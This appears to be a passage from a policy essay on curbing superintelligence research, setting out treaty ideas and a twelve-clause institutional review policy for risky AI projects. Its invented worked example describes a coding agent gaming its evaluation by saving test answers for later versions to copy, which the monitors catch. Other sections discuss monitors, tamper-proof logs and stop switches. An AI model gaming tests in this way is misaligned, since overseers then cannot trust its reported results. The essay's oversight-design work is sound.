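3. Countries outlaw research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.
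4. Checks on researchers include interviews and protection for whistleblowers, because chips reveal little about ideas.

The low limit on unregistered clusters makes sense because 16 H100s, at the speed assumed earlier, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. To get there faster, a cheat would have to hide far more chips or combine many small clusters.

The ban on research is harder to accept, but the agreement would weaken quickly without it. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, then in five years 10²⁴ operations will achieve what takes over 2 × 10²⁶ today. The treaty therefore has to restrict research on efficiency, much of which is done on ordinary computers and published as mathematics. A scientist could break the law by finding a better algorithm. Such a rule is close to the general control over science that Tabarrok and Hanson fear,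 even if it covers only a few topics.

The proposal concedes that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. A leading country would also lose some of its advantage. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* relays other critics' objection that a ban is unenforceable and would push research underground or toward less trustworthy states. The history of biological weapons gives this objection some support, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then ran an enormous secret programme. But that treaty had no inspectors, and data centres use so much power that they are easier to find than a laboratory growing bacteria. A country could still hide banned research much more easily than banned training.

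Less ambitious agreements are also possible. Craig Martin and Michael Kelly published another model in Just Security in November 2026. Representative Ro Khanna wants the United States and China to agree on basic inspections and safety standards, which would let each side practise checking the other before the stakes were high. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would direct the department it creates to work with the State Department to pursue international agreements. Some people in the technology industry told Casar that a mandatory domestic pause should wait for an international agreement. But a country with no limits of its own has little to offer in a negotiation.

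### Acting before the evidence is complete

People disagree about how much evidence of danger a government needs before it restricts research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence can lead governments to neglect whole categories of risk. Companies hold much of the relevant data and have little reason to share results that might bring regulation. The paper recommends that governments start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and report. The argument is stronger in a vulnerable world, where conclusive evidence of a black ball might come only from the catastrophe itself.

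There is also a good case for patience. An early rule may target the wrong danger and then prove hard to repeal. The American rules on pathogens held up tuberculosis research, and the delay may eventually harm patients. Hanson's warning about governing by extreme scenarios applies here. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and takes superintelligence seriously, praised Sanders and Casar for acting but wanted "a more measured approach".

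*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy should both follow evidence and generate it, for example through testing before release and legal protection for outside researchers. The two camps are close on this point, but they disagree more about what to do while the evidence is still coming in. That should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. An unnecessary reporting duty wastes some staff time and can expire after two years. An unnecessary ban on a field could prevent decades of useful discoveries, and failing to limit the most dangerous training runs could do far more harm.

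METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the kind of evidence a legislature would need before banning AI self-improvement. METR could make this estimate because Anthropic cooperated. Congress could require every large developer to give independent assessors the same access, and decide in advance what rate of acceleration would trigger a temporary halt.

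## A policy that a laboratory or university could adopt

Most current laws don't cover research that never reaches the public, so an institution that wants a check on such work has to write its own. The twelve clauses below combine existing policies with new proposals. No institution appears to use them as a set, but universities in Belgium and Germany, a Flemish funder and OpenAI have versions of many of them. Clauses without a named precedent are new, as are nearly all the numbers.

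### Which projects the panel sees

1. *Scope.* The policy covers every project that trains, modifies or tests an AI system, or uses one to design something capable of serious physical harm. It applies whoever pays for the work.
2. *Screening form.* Before starting, the project leader answers five yes-or-no questions and explains each "yes" in a few sentences.
3. *Full review.* A trained screener reads every form with a "yes" within three working days. The project goes to the panel if others could directly misuse the results to cause severe harm, if a mistake could hurt people outside the institution, or if the screener can't tell. Projects in which an AI system changes its own training or safeguards always go to the panel. The screener also checks a random tenth of the forms without a "yes".

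The policy applies to research regardless of who funds it, because a rule tied to grants leads to disputes like the one at Boston University, which had paid for its own virus experiments. It also covers software, even if nobody builds a physical product. The University of Namur's *Dual use* describes a Belgian committee with a similarly broad remit.

A good model for the form is the University of Antwerp's *Application form for ethical clearance*. Researchers answer four yes-or-no questions about defence partners, controlled goods, military uses and sanctions, then write a short reflection on possible misuse and on their partners' human rights record. An AI form needs different questions:

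- Could the results make it much easier to build a weapon that kills many people, or to break into well-defended computers?
- Will an AI system act on the internet or on other people's computers without a person approving each action?
- Will an AI system change its own training, its safeguards or the software that monitors it?
- Will anyone remove a model's safeguards, or train it to deceive people or resist control?
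- Will the team give outsiders weights, code or data that would help them do any of these things?

The questions are narrow because a broad one, such as "Could anyone misuse this?", would send most projects to full review. Deliberate misuse came up in most of the Stanford HAI projects that the university's panel reviewed. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), who work for a joint committee of Germany's main research funder and its national academy, use a similarly narrow test in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*. The committee calls research "of concern" only if people could misuse it directly and do significant damage. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert find that such research is rare in universities.

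Systems that change their own training go straight to the panel because a researcher can easily underestimate a small experiment of this kind. The University of Antwerp's *Defence-related research* similarly requires the ethics committee to screen every defence-related project.

### Who decides, and how quickly

4. *Panel.* Seven paid members serve three-year terms and decide by majority. Three know AI research well, one knows computer security, one knows law or ethics, and two come from outside the institution. Nobody votes on a project that they work on, supervise or could profit from. For each project, one member writes the strongest case against approval, and the project leader answers it.
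5. *Power to stop work.* A project under full review starts only with the panel's written approval, and the chair can suspend it at any time. If nobody answers a serious alert within 30 minutes, the computing job stops automatically. Staff rehearse a stop twice a year.
6. *Deadlines.* The panel decides within 20 working days, or 40 if it needs an outside specialist. Silence never counts as approval.
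7. *Appeal.* The project leader can appeal to three people who took no part in the decision, two of them from outside the institution. Anyone on the project team can also appeal against an approval. The appeal takes at most 15 working days, and the disputed work waits.

The idea of a written case against approval comes from the guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second person looks for holes in the safety argument for a training run, and the training team has to respond. Each senior reviewer, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can then veto the run. Giving every member a veto would suit a panel of seven less well, because one mistaken objection could block a sound project.

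Many existing committees can only advise. At Hasselt University in Belgium, senior management reviews the committee's advice before the final decision, according to the university's *Ethics Committee on Human Rights and Research Security*. German committees leave the decision with the researcher. Other Belgian universities are stricter. Applicants at Antwerp sign a declaration that they cannot start their research without a positive opinion and will stop it if necessary. Under its *Ethics and International Collaboration Procedure*, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel does not sign contracts for international projects that ignore its committee's advice.

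Some evidence suggests that committees use their power to stop work. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that tracks OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Zico Kolter, chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testifying in court that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed.

Rehearsals are less common in such policies than rules about who decides. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, find that US proposals for stopping an AI system that has escaped control concentrate on who should give the order and neglect how to carry it out. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A laboratory can shut down its own computers more easily, but it should still test the off switch before an emergency.

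The deadlines are within the range used in Germany, where committees take between one week and three months. The Max Planck Society's Ethics Council usually meets four times a year but can deal with urgent requests in between, according to the society's *Verantwortungsvolle Erforschung und Entwicklung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2024). Quarterly meetings would be too slow for most AI projects.

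Team members can appeal against an approval because otherwise every successful appeal would make the system more permissive.

### While the work is going on

8. *Changes.* The project leader returns to the panel before changing the model, the data or the purpose, giving new people access, or using more than three times the approved computing power. If the system shows a dangerous ability that nobody expected, the team stops and reports it the same day.
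9. *Access and security.* Only named people can use a model under full review. It runs on isolated computers with monitoring, and neither the model nor the team can alter the logs. The institution pays for these precautions.

FWO, a Flemish research funder, warns applicants that new risks that arise during a project may require additional ethics approval. The list of specific changes leaves less to the project leader's judgement than Zurich's rules do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which extensive testing beforehand missed problems.

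The Max Planck Society suggests monitoring systems and emergency shutdown features to keep people in control of AI that works unsupervised. OpenAI's guidelines also include tamper-proof records, which let investigators reconstruct what happened. Monitoring as thorough as OpenAI's is expensive, so if a university required it without paying for it, the main effect would be to exclude its poorer research groups.

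### What other people learn

10. *Publication.* The panel decides separately on the findings, method, code and weights of a project under full review. It gives a written reason for withholding anything and reconsiders within six months. Embarrassment and commercial value never count as safety reasons.
11. *Incidents.* Anyone can report an accident or near miss directly to the panel, and nobody may punish them for it. The institution tells affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishes an account within 90 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
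12. *Yearly figures.* The institution publishes the number of forms, full reviews, conditions, refusals, appeals, stops, incidents and withheld results, along with the typical waiting time. It revises the policy every year.

The Max Planck Society also puts safety before openness when the two conflict, for example by changing how researchers communicate their results. Some German committees have told biologists to come back to them with risky results on potential pandemic pathogens before publishing. If several institutions hold the same dangerous finding, they need a joint rule on publishing it. A US university should take legal advice before withholding a result, since withholding it could bring the work under export controls.

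OpenAI's September guidelines contain similar promises to notify affected outsiders quickly and publish the findings of serious investigations.

Yearly figures should be compulsory because voluntary surveys leave large gaps. Only 72 of the 142 German contact persons took part in the latest survey that Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert report, and they didn't name the field for half of the 30 projects they mentioned. The Max Planck Society reviews its AI guidance every five years, but this policy would be revised yearly because a question about AI capabilities can go out of date in months.

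A company needs tighter internal controls than a university because its models are more capable and its reviewers depend on managers who want to launch them. It also has a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, which a university mostly lacks.

| | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Panel reports to | The academic senate | Non-executive directors |
| Additional reviews | Before outside partners get access | Before staff use a model, and again before release |
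| Monitoring | Projects under full review | All frontier training, testing and internal use |
| Publication | Everything, unless the panel gives a safety reason | Trade secrets can stay secret, but not the results of safety tests |
| Outside check | Panel members from other universities | Resident assessors who are free to publish |

### An invented project, from form to publication

Suppose five researchers at a university want to train coding agents that rewrite their own training code. They plan to use a small open model on 32 chips and measure how much sooner each new version reaches a target score.

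The project leader answers "yes" to the questions about self-modification and about releasing code, so the screener passes the form to the panel. The panel invites a specialist from another university. The member who argues against approval raises two dangers: the agents might tamper with the test, and a working method might help a much richer laboratory develop far more powerful models faster. The researchers offer to keep the scoring software on a separate machine. Neither they nor the panel have a good answer to the worry about richer laboratories, because an experiment on 32 chips gives little idea of what the method would do on 100,000.

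On the eighteenth working day, the panel approves the project with conditions. The computers must have no internet connection, and a researcher must read every code change before the next round of training. Work must stop if an agent contacts anything outside, touches the scoring software, the logs or the monitors, or appears to speed up training by more than 25% in one round.

At three in the morning in week seven, training appears to speed up by 31%. Nobody answers the alert, so the job stops half an hour later. The researchers find that an agent had saved the test answers in a shared folder and the next version had copied them. Without the answers, the improvement is 6%. Nobody was harmed, but the group reports a near miss, closes the folder and gets permission to resume.

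In month four the group asks for a stronger model and ten times as much computing power. The panel first wants evidence that the monitors would catch cheating. The researchers plant 40 tricks in the code, and the monitors catch 37. The panel allows three times the computing power but refuses the stronger model, and the leader appeals without success.

The paper comes out in month ten with the measurements, an account of the cheating and the monitoring software. The panel withholds the complete training code for six months but lets two other groups check it. By the time the panel reconsiders, a company has published a similar method, so the code goes online. The delay achieves very little in this case. The stop rule is more useful, because without it the group might have published a 31% improvement that didn't exist.

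### How much work the screening takes

Suppose an institution starts 1,000 AI projects a year, of which 10 are hazardous. Assume for now that every flagged project goes straight to full review. If the form flags 80% of the hazardous projects and 5% of the rest, it finds 8, misses 2 and raises about 50 false alarms, so only about one flag in seven is correct. At ten hours per full review, the panel spends about 575 hours, or roughly a third of one person's working year. The researchers spend another 250 hours on the forms if each takes 15 minutes.

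| Screening | Hazardous projects found | Missed | False alarms | Share of full reviews that find a hazard | Reviewers' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 8 | 2 | 50 | 1 in 7 | 575 |
| Stricter: catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 9 | 1 | 99 | 1 in 12 | 1,080 |
| Very strict: catches 95%, wrongly flags 20% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 198 | 1 in 22 | 2,075 |
| Stricter form, then a one-hour check | 8.6 | 1.4 | 30 | 1 in 4.5 | 490 |

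The stricter form takes about 500 more hours than the basic form and finds one more hazardous project. The very strict form takes almost 1,000 hours more than that and finds one extra hazardous project every two years. It may not find even that many, because reviewers who have just read twenty harmless proposals are likely to read the next one less carefully.

The policy therefore combines a fairly strict form with a screener. The last row shows the results if the screener spends an hour on each flagged project, passes on 95% of the hazardous ones and dismisses 70% of the false alarms. The combination finds slightly more hazardous projects than the basic form and takes less time.

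All these rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on how common hazardous projects are. If only one project in 1,000 were hazardous, about one in 63 of the projects that the basic form flags would be hazardous. The random check of a tenth of the other forms has only a 10% chance of including the one hazardous project that the stricter form misses. Its main use is to give project leaders a reason to answer honestly.

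### Objections to compulsory review

The review could become a formality. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticizes plans to let companies deploy a model once auditors accept a written argument that it is safe. He writes that nobody yet knows how to make such an argument compelling for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and that the pressure to continue will be strong. He expects companies to carry on dangerously with "a stamp of approval". He adds that checks at deployment may come too late, and that thieves could steal research ideas from a company even if it never releases a dangerous model.

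The clauses answer part of this criticism because they apply before training starts and cover security. The written case against approval makes it harder to approve a project without proper scrutiny, and the yearly figures would show if a panel never refuses or changes anything. But the panel must also be willing to refuse a project because nobody can show that it is safe. This would seldom happen at a university, but it might happen at a frontier company with the next big training run. A chief executive who couldn't accept such a refusal would have little reason to adopt the policy.

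Most projects would lose only the 15 minutes it takes to fill in the form. A full review could take a month or two, which is tolerable for a three-year grant but difficult for a company that runs new experiments every week. The panel could approve a series of similar experiments at once, with fixed limits on the model, its access and its computing power. Safety research should get the same review, because safety researchers sometimes remove safeguards or train models to deceive, but it should go to the front of the queue.

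There is little evidence on whether such reviews discourage valuable research, but it gives some cause for concern. Some German universities have "civil clauses", which commit them to peaceful research. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert describe a 2023 conference in Berlin where participants noted that these clauses often made topics taboo even when the research was also relevant to defence. This was a remark in a discussion, not a measurement. In AI, a student might avoid studying how models deceive people because the form looks intimidating. To counter this, the panel should record what harm could follow from *not* doing the research, a question already on German committees' list. It should also give informal advice before anyone writes a grant application.

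Academic freedom is a harder problem, because some institutions deliberately leave these decisions to researchers. The Max Planck Society's *Science guided by ethics* expects scientists to weigh their freedom against the risks and make a "responsible personal decision" about the boundaries of their work. Germany's constitution protects freedom of research, and the joint committee declines to prescribe "red lines" for everyone. The best argument for a binding decision is that other people bear most of the risk. This justifies stopping a dangerous experiment but not suppressing an unwelcome opinion. The panel should therefore restrict only methods, access and technical details, and never consider whether a conclusion is politically convenient. A German university would need legal advice on whether it could impose even these limits.

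Reviewers may also know too little about AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that many ethics committees lack the expertise, training and resources to assess it, and that institutions have traditionally treated committee work as voluntary and unpaid. German committees seem to get little practice, since contact persons assigned only two of the 30 projects from 2022 and 2023 to computer science. Paying members helps. Smaller universities could also share a panel, as 15 Bavarian universities and a competence centre do, which would then see more cases and could afford better specialists. But many of the best specialists in frontier models work for the developers or their competitors, so the panel will sometimes have to choose between expertise and independence.

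Finally, researchers might move to a less careful institution. Nobody seems to have measured how often they do. Moving would be easiest for a small group that needs little computing power and hardest for people who depend on a company's data centre. According to the University of Antwerp, Flemish universities have agreed on a common framework for assessing these projects, so researchers gain less by moving between them. Researchers also have less reason to leave if the panel sets conditions instead of refusing. In 2022 and 2023, German committees approved at least seven projects without conditions and eleven with conditions, and advised against only two outright. If a project has several partners, the strictest partner's rules should apply to all of it. Otherwise the group could run the risky experiment on whichever campus has the weakest review.
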